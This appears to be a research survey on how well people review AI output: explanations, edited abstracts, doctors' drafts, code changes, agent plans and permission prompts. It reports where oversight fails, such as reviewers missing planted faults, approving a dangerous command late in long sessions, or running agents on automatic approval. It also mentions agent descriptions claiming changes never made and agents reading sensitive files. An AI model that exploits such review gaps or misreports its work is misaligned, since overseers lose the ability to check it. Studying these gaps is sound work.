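Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well Theta had justified its explained answers at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The researchers had obtained the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

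The high rate of agreement with wrong bare answers is partly due to the choice of questions. Most people would have guessed wrong without Theta, so its wrong answers often matched what they already thought. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

Whether explanations do harm overall depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50 per cent of the time, and participants answered 44 or 45 per cent of the questions correctly with bare answers, 48 per cent with explanations and 53 per cent with sources. If people agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would score 65 per cent with bare answers, 71 per cent with sources and 75 per cent with explanations. A convincing explanation helps when the AI is usually right because it makes people less likely to overrule correct answers, but it also leads them to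 let through more of the remaining errors.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People opened at least one source in only 26 per cent of the cases where they could, and those who did spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount whatever they answered, so participants had little reason to spend the extra minute.

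When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who saw sources but opened none. The difference may be partly due to the kind of person who opens sources. Most people who opened one still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. This is another reason to distrust clicks as a measure of how closely people review an answer.

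Visible sources also made people more confident in their answers, including when Theta was wrong. Some participants wrote that links alone made a response more credible, and others treated missing links as a warning. Invented citations could make a report seem more credible in the same way, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that, because their links all led to genuine pages.

Participants could not question Theta, but an earlier part of the same study let 16 people talk to ChatGPT freely. Each answered three questions, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. The final answer changed in only 3 of 47 attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that questioning the AI is a weak substitute for checking its sources.

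### Contradictions in plain view

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could see the problem without outside knowledge. In the Brazil question, for example, the wrong version answered "yes" and then put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half of South America's total of about 430 million. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the consistent ones. The contradictions made some readers more cautious, but most still accepted the answer, even in a text of fewer than 180 words.

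In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI responses to questions from a standard test of critical thinking. Each response worked through an analysis and ended with a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers reversed the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged, so to catch the error participants only had to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the analysis.

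The estimated chance of noticing was 25 per cent for short responses, 54 per cent for medium ones and 31 per cent for long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium length may give readers enough reasoning to work with without overwhelming them, but the evidence for this is thin. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the long ones were short compared with a report. The researchers sorted the 15 responses by word count rather than producing each one at several lengths. Only seven had a false conclusion, so each length group contained two or three of those on average, and one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The margins of error are also wide, at 36 to 71 per cent for medium responses and 17 to 49 per cent for long ones.

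The participants' written comments suggest how the errors got through. Some people noticed that the conclusion didn't match the analysis. Others found the analysis sound and deferred to the conclusion without checking that the two matched. Friedman and colleagues propose separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the page to make a mismatch easier to notice, but they haven't tested this. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied how an AI system revealed its reasoning and found no significant effect. Users cared more about how reliable the reasoning was than about its format.

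Kim and colleagues used explanations from the mid-2024 version of ChatGPT, and Friedman and colleagues used responses from GPT-5 in August 2025. If newer systems contradict themselves less often, reviewers will lose one of the few signs of error they can find without checking another source. They will also encounter fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to notice.

### When reviewers can edit the draft

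Most people who review documents at work can edit them, and researchers can count the edits. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to edit. Some participants received the original abstracts from 45 papers published in 2024, and others received versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Everyone could compare the abstracts with extracts from the papers. Participants could earn a $15 bonus, equal to their basic pay, if independent reviewers accepted one of their edited abstracts, chosen at random.

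Even with money at stake, participants who didn't know who had written the abstracts edited the AI-written ones less, changing about 245 characters on average, compared with 310 in the human-written ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was about 63 characters, or roughly ten words. Participants also rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68, and people who found an abstract more readable edited it less.

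But lighter editing doesn't necessarily mean a worse review, because the AI abstracts may have needed less work. Hazra and colleagues hadn't planted any errors, and independent reviewers accepted 71 per cent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 per cent of the edited human ones, a difference that chance can easily explain.

Unlike the other participants, those with doctorates edited the AI text more heavily than the human text. Together with Atlassian's result for managers, this suggests that experience helps protect people from being misled by smooth writing. The kind of experience may matter, though, because in Hazra and colleagues' experiment neither familiarity with AI tools nor trust in them made much difference to how heavily people edited.

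Telling people that an AI system had written an abstract didn't make them edit it more. The average amount of editing fell from 245 characters to 210, though this could be chance. Disclosing the author also reduced the editing of human-written abstracts, from 310 characters to 248, perhaps because people are reluctant to rewrite a known author's work. Labeling documents "AI-generated" may therefore not make people review them more closely.

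*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 auditors whose whole task was to find faults. They tried to provoke bad behaviour from shopping chatbots, with and without the help of AI agents. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures, and another drafted the audit report. With this help, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. The auditors had the final say on what counted as a failure and what went into the report, but they often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. They had seen the chatbot's behaviour themselves, so they were well placed to correct a poor account of it. But the agents' work may have needed little correction, so we can't tell from the number of edits how closely the auditors reviewed it.

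### Errors in doctors' messages

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors worked through 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to the medical reference service epocrates, they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

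If 13 to 15 doctors in 20 let an error through, doctors sent 65 to 75 per cent of the faulty replies with the error still in them. They sent only 35 to 45 per cent unedited, so in roughly three cases in ten a doctor must have edited the draft but left the error in. Anyone who takes an edit as proof of a proper review would count those cases as successes.

The doctors were experts reviewing a reply to a single patient, a far smaller task than reviewing a long report, so length can't be the main reason they missed these errors. Three-quarters of them considered the drafts safe to use, so they may have seen little need to check them. Biro and colleagues didn't compare polished drafts with rough ones, and the doctors might have missed the same errors in a colleague's clumsy note, but the fluency of AI drafts is a plausible cause. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises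 an experiment in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies to patients as more readable and empathetic than real doctors' replies, but no more accurate.

Doctors in real clinics don't seem to accept such drafts readily. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real pilots, and a nearly universal need to edit drafts before sending them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts create more editing work. Biro and colleagues' simulation may therefore overstate how often faulty messages reach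 patients, because doctors at work can ignore a draft and write their own reply. But low use doesn't show that doctors catch the errors in the drafts they do use.

The kind of error also affects whether reviewers catch it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. The error was easy to recognise because it concerned a simple fact, whether the doctor had fitted a splint.

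*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, but adds that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. The hospital audit also found six omissions in the AI drafts, but when doctors wrote the same notes by hand they left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases, so most of the missing details probably mattered little. The plan missing from Atlassian's proposal did matter, and polish made reviewers less likely to mention the gap.

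### Labels, warnings and highlighting

Of the remedies tested on documents, Atlassian's "Early Draft" label is the easiest to apply, and it didn't lower reviewers' opinion of the author's effort. In the labelled group, 69 per cent of reviewers thought the author had put in a high level of effort, compared with 64 per cent for the same polished text without the label. The label came with a request for feedback, so we can't tell whether the label was needed or the request alone would have been enough.

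The draft label suits a document that is an early draft. When the insurance engineer receives the report for final approval, calling it a draft would be false, and if a company put the label on everything, its staff would soon learn to ignore it. The sender could still ask her a specific question, such as whether the cost estimates on certain pages are plausible. These experiments did not test specific questions, but asking them would address the same reluctance to criticise.

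Another remedy is to make the wording of an answer match the system's uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much less confident after reading "I am not sure" than after "I am sure", regardless of the explanation's length. They then selected from their results the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence better matched how often the AI was right, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations. They didn't choose more correct answers, though, since most couldn't improve on the AI's answer even when they knew it was doubtful. A reviewer with the relevant expertise could use the warning to decide what to check.

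Highlighting is meant to direct reviewers' attention to specific statements. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a trial by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's business researchers had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, and could use as much as they liked of the text ChatGPT had produced. For one group, coloured highlighting marked statements that were probably false, and a list below the text showed information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A second group had the same help, plus another colour for statements that were probably correct. A control group had plain text.

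The control group detected 17 per cent of the omissions. The group that saw only warnings detected 54 per cent, and the group that also saw the probably correct statements marked detected 48 per cent. The control group also missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, by 31 per cent in one task and 10 per cent in the other. Warnings alone didn't add a statistically significant amount of time. Marking the probably correct statements as well raised the time by 43 per cent in one task and 61 per cent in the other, but didn't help people detect more omissions.

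These are large improvements, but the highlighting was more accurate than a real tool's would be, since a real tool would miss some errors and flag some true statements. The researchers produced the highlighting with a mixture of algorithms and human work, to imitate a tool that didn't yet exist. People detected only about half of the omissions, even though a list of them appeared directly below the text. Their finished summaries were 60 to 80 per cent identical to ChatGPT's version, so apparently many people started from its text and made limited changes. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the version of ChatGPT.

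Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had less success with highlighting. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered on their own, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Some saw the advice with its uncertain words highlighted. Others saw a warning to verify it, or advice that gave guidance without stating the answer.

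Of the three remedies, highlighting had the least effect on how far people relied on the advice, and participants liked it less than plain advice. The result probably differed from the Accenture trial's because the colours meant different things. Accenture's staff saw which statements were probably false or missing, while Bo and colleagues' participants saw which words the model had chosen with low confidence. A model can have low confidence when choosing between two harmless synonyms, yet high confidence in the words of a bad argument. Errors on logic questions also lie in the reasoning, so no single word reveals them.

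The other remedies in that experiment made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Similarly, a reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will reject more faulty work but also more work that was fine. Only the warning to verify improved people's ability to choose between the AI's answer and their own, and only on the logic questions. Withholding the answer made people better at relying on their own judgement when they should, but they took considerably longer.

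## Experiments with code changes

Experiments on documents have mostly varied the wording or markup of a text, while experiments on code review have more often varied where a fault sits in a change or who reviewers think wrote the change. Researchers studied change size and fault position well before coding agents existed, and their results still matter because agents make long changes very easy to produce.

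### Size and position before coding agents

People who advise programmers to keep changes small and read them slowly often cite Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), an industry study of reviews at Cisco, published by the software company SmartBear. The study was observational and programmers chose the size of their changes, so any link between size and defects is hard to interpret. If reviewers report fewer defects per line in larger changes, they may be missing more, or the larger changes may contain more harmless renaming, as the insurance engineer's June pull requests might have done. Experiments with planted faults avoid this problem.

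Baum and colleagues (2019) ran a controlled experiment on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers with more working memory found more "delocalised" defects, which reviewers can spot only by combining information from separate parts of the code. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other defects. Although this finding comes from an experiment, it is a correlation, because researchers cannot assign people different levels of working memory.

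Long changes might be disproportionately hard to review because the number of pairs of lines that could conflict grows much faster than the number of lines. A 60-line change contains 1,770 such pairs, and a 600-line change contains 179,700. The two lines in most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to work out which pairs are related.

Fregnan and colleagues studied whether a file's position in the list of changes affects how closely people review it. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, files nearer the top received more comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of lines added. Files whose names come early in the alphabet may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

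They asked 106 people to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and didn't tell them that it contained two planted faults. One was a corner case. The documentation promised a 10 per cent discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program charge British customers double the correct shipping cost. Some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

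The odds of finding the discount fault were 64 per cent lower when its file came last. If 60 per cent of reviewers found the fault when its file came first, about 35 per cent would find it when the file came last. Position made no difference to how often reviewers found the shipping fault. That fault, a missing "break", may stand out because it interrupts a repeated pattern, while the discount fault is visible only to someone who compares the code with the comment above it. This explanation is a guess, because there was only one fault of each kind.

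The wording and length of the change were the same for all participants, so neither polish nor length can explain the result. Attention seems to have faded over fewer than 320 lines, and it would probably fade at least as much over a few thousand. Fregnan and colleagues didn't test a change that long. They chose five files partly because they expected more participants to abandon a longer review.

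### Labelling code as AI-written

Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers examine code more closely when they believe an AI system wrote it. They used no AI-written code, instead taking Python code from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. They cut this code down to four files averaging 77 lines, planted faults, and presented each file as a pull request.

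Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four files, with up to ten minutes for each. In two of the files, a label said that CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, had generated one or two passages of 2 to 25 lines, and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others.

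Participants fixated for longer on the labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds on one six-line passage that took about 15 seconds on average. On a 25-line passage it added about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent. The label made little difference to passages that were quick to read. The length of the jumps between fixations usually changed by only 2 or 3 pixels in about 100.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends on using short jumps to measure thoroughness. Someone who makes jumps of the same length but pauses longer, or comes back to a line twice, may well be thinking harder about the code. The researchers cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more bugs. Their experiment could have tested this because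 it contained planted faults, but they didn't score whether participants found them.

Reviewers may also have spent the extra time for reasons other than a belief about AI. The label came with coloured highlighting, which could attract attention whatever the label said. It also included a prompt that reviewers could compare with the code, and 14 of the 32 said they had used it. Some treated the prompt as a requirement for the code, and others as documentation. A better control would highlight the same passage, attribute it to a colleague and show the colleague's instructions.

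Because people wrote all the code, the experiment isolates the effect of labeling it as machine-written. It can't show how reviewers respond to any differences in the code itself, such as the longer functions, extra comments or neater formatting that agents may produce.

In interviews, 20 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. One game developer said he would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same code from an AI system would immediately look odd to him.

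Other experiments on labels have had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often if the label attributed them to a machine, in this case an older kind of automated repair tool. Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were repairing, and those participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. Because they had to repair the code, they had more reason to understand it than a reviewer has.

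Labels unrelated to AI can also change how people look at code without changing what they decide. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six patches to a charting program, and varied whether each patch was labeled high or low priority. The label affected how long students took, and they put more visual effort into high-priority patches. They also rated those patches as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality. But priority didn't significantly affect whether they accepted a patch. A label that makes people look longer at AI-written code might likewise have little effect on what they approve.

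### Complexity, size and descriptions

In the largest of the experiments on labels, described by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. They varied the revision's complexity and whether the label attributed it to a person or an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

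On the whole, developers seem not to have rejected difficult code when they didn't understand it. The reason isn't clear from this result. They may have read the complex code closely and failed to recognise the fault, or decided that a full check wasn't worth the effort. Complexity is also different from size, since ten lines of nested conditions can be harder to check than 200 lines of simple settings.

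No experiment seems to have varied the number of lines in an AI-written change while keeping the faults the same. One obstacle is time, since carefully reviewing a single 600-line change could take each participant two hours. Researchers would also have to decide what the extra lines contain. Adding harmless renaming would test whether people can find a fault among distractions. Having an agent write the same feature in 60 lines and in 600 would be closer to what reviewers face, but the longer version would probably also be more complex. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of fatigue and excessive trust among reviewers of AI-authored pull requests as future work.

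Few experiments have also tested how the descriptions that agents attach to their changes affect review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) finds that reviewers respond faster to pull requests with more structured descriptions, though this could be because those pull requests contain simpler changes. A clear description is useful only if it is accurate, and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) finds that some descriptions include changes the agent never made. An experimenter could give reviewers the same code with a terse, detailed, or detailed but wrong description, and count how many planted faults they find with each.

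### Authors who don't know their own code

A reviewer who can't tell what a line of code is for can usually ask its author, but that helps only if the author knows what it is for. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how well people understand code they have produced with an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files and asked them to accept or reject each edit. The other group used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

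The students then answered questions about their own code. They could see only the snippets that the questions quoted, and nobody had told them to expect a test.

| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
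| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the question about equivalent snippets, students who had used the agent did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they barely recognised their own code. This may not be a problem for a reviewer, since an author can look at the code again before replying. More worryingly, they were worse than students who had written the code themselves at explaining what a snippet was for while looking at it. But they predicted the effects of a change equally well.

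The agent group also had more code to remember. Its main program files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, partly because its students had completed more of the task. Within the agent group, students with shorter files and a smaller share of comment lines understood their code better. This is indirect evidence that length makes AI-written code harder to understand, but Balepur and colleagues call it exploratory, and students with shorter programs may have differed in other ways.

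The way students accepted the agent's edits was also related to their understanding. Six students sometimes let edits through automatically by sending the next prompt without deciding on the last edit, and they averaged 62 per cent on the questions. The 20 who used the "Accept All" button averaged 66 per cent, and the seven who accepted files individually averaged 78 per cent. These groups overlap, and the seven had also done better on a web programming test before the experiment. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average, which was about 84 per cent based on the four rows of the table.

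The participants were students earning course credit, and a professional who has to maintain the code for years has more reason to read it. But some participants said they saw no need to review the edits because they could see the website working, and professionals can be tempted in the same way. If the insurance engineer's colleague submits a refund change because it appears to work, the engineer may be the first person to read it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes the reviewer of AI-written code as often also being its co-author, with deep knowledge of its rationale, but Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that co-authors may know much less about the code.

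Students who said they understood their code tended to score higher, so a reviewer could learn something by asking the author of a change whether they understand how it works, at least when the author has no reason to exaggerate.

### The same facts in three layouts

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people and coding agents need a shared record of a project's decisions, which they call a consensus layer. To test ways of presenting such a record, they asked ten experienced researchers and developers to judge two proposed changes in three layouts, all containing the same facts. The first layout grouped the facts by source, such as the original request, the company's policy and the test results. The second arranged them as a ledger with cross-references, and the third added an index of how the records were connected.

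Each participant judged both changes in every layout, which gave 20 answers per layout. The three layouts had 18, 20 and 20 fully correct answers. The two answers marked wrong came from one participant, who had labelled the evidence "adequate" because it was adequate for rejecting the change, while the researchers meant adequate for approving it. If those two answers are counted as correct based on the participant's reasoning, all three layouts scored 20 out of 20.

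When everyone gets everything right, a test can't show which layout is better, because no layout could raise the score. It also can't show that the layouts are equally good. Even if the 20 answers had come from 20 different people, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent.

The questions were easy for several reasons. Participants read short summaries of the facts and never had to find a problem in a diff. Both changes needed to be stopped, so someone who rejected everything would have been right each time. Participants also had plenty of practice, though nobody told them the right answers. They had already seen the two changes in a pilot where every answer was correct, and they then judged both in all three layouts.

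Although the third layout took up more than twice as much space as the first, participants found all three about equally demanding. The extra material only repeated connections between facts that participants had already handled without difficulty, so this result is not evidence that length does no harm.

### Reordering and splitting changes

If reviewers pay less attention to later files, a review tool could put the riskiest files first, as Fregnan and colleagues suggest. But moving one file up the list moves another down. In their experiment, putting the discount file first was better because reviewers found the shipping fault equally often in either position. The researchers knew this only because they had planted both faults. A tool would have to predict which files contain faults, and if it predicts badly, it could move those files to the end.

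In *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), Bagirov and colleagues assessed the alphabetical order of files in a large project, the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA. They identified the files that needed most attention from reviewers and measured how far down the list the first of these appeared. On one of their measures, a list scores 1 if such a file comes first and 0.25 if it comes fourth. This is useful for comparing possible orders, but it can't show whether a better order would help reviewers find more faults.

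Authors can also leave the order alone and tell reviewers where to start. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Spadini and colleagues tried something similar, showing reviewers an existing comment about one bug. The comment didn't make them overlook other kinds of bug, and it reminded them of a kind that they didn't usually look for. A note such as "check the discount levels" might work in the same way if its writer knows where the risks are, but an author who hasn't read the change is unlikely to know.

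Splitting a change into smaller ones gives each part its own review and lets the reviewer take breaks. The experiments on position suggest this could help, because some files that came late in the original change would come first in a smaller one. If she reviewed all the parts in one sitting, her attention might still fade over the session, which would reduce the benefit. Khojah and colleagues recommend that companies limit the size of AI-generated code and have people review it before it grows large and complex, though their experiment tested neither measure.

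The main objection to dividing a change into small pieces is that the reviewer may never see the design as a whole. Suppose two lines in a 600-line change conflict. If the author divides the change at random into ten equal parts, the two lines have only about a 10 per cent chance of landing in the same part. Keeping related code together improves the odds, but some of it always ends up in different parts. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, finding faults of this kind also depended most on working memory, and a reviewer who sees the two lines on different days has even more to remember.

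Wang and colleagues give an example of such a conflict. One of their reviews concerned a quiz program in which every question was supposed to have exactly three hints. The code that generates the hints adds any that are missing but passes extra ones along. The page displays whatever hints it receives, and another component has labels for three. Each part looks reasonable on its own, and only someone who reads them together will ask what prevents a fourth hint.

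They also give a hypothetical example in which a team asks several agents to make slow operations run in the background without disrupting existing users. One agent makes the operation return a job number, another changes how programmers call it but still makes them wait, and a third expects a notification when the work is done. Each change passes its own tests, but the changes don't work together. A reviewer could read every line and still approve all three, because the mistake was that nobody decided how they should fit together.

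Wang and colleagues propose an extra review of the whole project when a change affects things like permissions or connections that other programs rely on, and ordinary review for other changes. A team could also approve an overall design first and check each small change against it, which would make splitting the work safer if the design was sound.

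## Studies of how people approve plans and agent actions

Approving a design before an agent writes code only helps if people can find the design's faults. Faults can be hard to notice in a plan because there is no code to test yet, and a numbered list with a missing step looks as tidy as a complete one. Length is unlikely to be the reason a reviewer misses a fault, since a plan often fits on one screen and takes minutes to read, which should make it easier to review than a 600-line change.

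### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people recruited online handled an agent's plans for six everyday tasks. Three of the plans were correct and three were faulty. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and carried out the plans in a simulated environment.

About half the participants could edit each plan before the agent started. They could rewrite, add or delete steps, split one step into two, and open a list of the actions available to the agent. The others could not change the plan. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected each action, while the rest let the agent run without intervening. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and earned an extra five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

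The request to pay off a credit card gave only the card's last five digits, and the plan lacked a step to look up the full number. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

In the table, the trust figures come from the 127 participants who couldn't edit, and the researchers rated quality from 1 to 5.

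| Task | Fault in the plan | Trusted the plan | Quality as written | Average quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 84% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay off a credit card | Missing step | 84% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | Last step matches no available action | 94% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | None | 95% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | None | 86% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
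| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, participants trusted the faulty plans 87 per cent of the time, and the correct plans also 87 per cent of the time.

Editing didn't help much. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They improved the currency plan slightly, left the credit card plan about as good as before, and made the other four worse. They deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, although adding a step was the natural way to repair the credit card plan. The agent never completed the currency task correctly without editing, but did so in 10 to 13 per cent of cases after editing. In the alarm task, where the original plan was already right, correct results fell from about 92 per cent to just under 80. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing may do slightly more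 harm than these figures show.

A weakness of the trust figures is that He and colleagues asked participants whether they expected a correct outcome, but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The Japan plan was correct, yet the agent usually chose the wrong route when it carried the plan out, so the people who trusted it were mostly wrong about the outcome. Trusting the faulty credit card plan may have been reasonable, because it led to a correct result 78 per cent of the time when the agent worked alone, even though He and colleagues write in the appendix that the agent couldn't complete the task without the missing step.

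The currency plan is better evidence, because it always failed unless someone edited it, yet most people trusted it. But to spot the fault, they had to remember the one-action-per-step rule, which they had just learned in a tutorial.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them plausible. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". If so, polish led people to misjudge the plans, but all six plans had the same tidy format, so the experiment can't show that the format was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to give another group the same steps in an untidy note.

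In the Japan task, checking the agent's actions helped more than editing the plan, but most people still got the wrong trip. Those who could reject each action got the right one in 22 or 23 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for those who let the agent run.

GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model in 2025, and current agents would probably avoid a fault like the double transaction. The participants were also running errands the researchers had invented, so they had less reason to notice a missing step than people planning their own work. People working on their own projects seem more critical of plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. This isn't a detection rate, because users may have changed their minds rather than found a fault, but it suggests that they don't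 approve plans automatically.

### Approving one action at a time

The same users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts, in which the agent asks to take a single action such as running a command. The low rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 99.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

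Permission prompts are short and have little polish, so neither length nor polish can explain these results. The decline suggests that the number of prompts matters, but it could be partly due to differences between people, since testers who click quickly may get through more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a commercial decision to have an automated check approve most actions by default.

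In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who review code carefully also review an agent's actions carefully. One doesn't guarantee the other, because an action may leave no trace in the code. If an agent opens a file of database passwords while repairing the refund calculation, the insurance engineer could read every changed line without finding out.

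The researchers recruited developers through social media, referrals and a paid survey site in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding many that were incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast. Most of the 203 respondents lived in the United States, and half used coding agents every day. They were asked how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

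Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If the rate among the other developers is 67 per cent, the rate among those who said they reviewed carefully could be anywhere from 45 to 74 per cent, given the margin of error.

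"At least one type" is also an easy threshold to meet, because a developer who approves only web searches without a close look counts the same as one who approves everything that way. Approving a familiar, harmless action without a close look can be sensible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also doesn't record what the developers actually clicked.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and the reading of sensitive files. But 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, in case heavy users both heard of more problems and approved more actions.

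### Automatic approval and interruption

Many experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval instead of answering prompts. According to Blockchain News, usage figures published by Anthropic in February 2026 show that new users do this in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by the time they have completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

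These users may be supervising the agent differently rather than less. Someone who has turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and has to interrupt it instead. Part of the increase in interruptions may therefore replace refusals without adding control. Watching the work as a whole could even be more effective than answering prompts, if people catch only one dangerous command in twenty after a long run of prompts.

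An engineer can interrupt an agent that is building the wrong page after five minutes and lose little, but she will probably be too late to stop it from deleting a database. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command.

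The usage figures are averages that could combine two kinds of experienced user, one who watches closely and interrupts often, and another who turns on automatic approval and stops watching. Anthropic adds, in the full text of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) carried by The Greek Courier, that its agent asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy make up for it with closer approval or extra safeguards.

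### Longer plans and specifications

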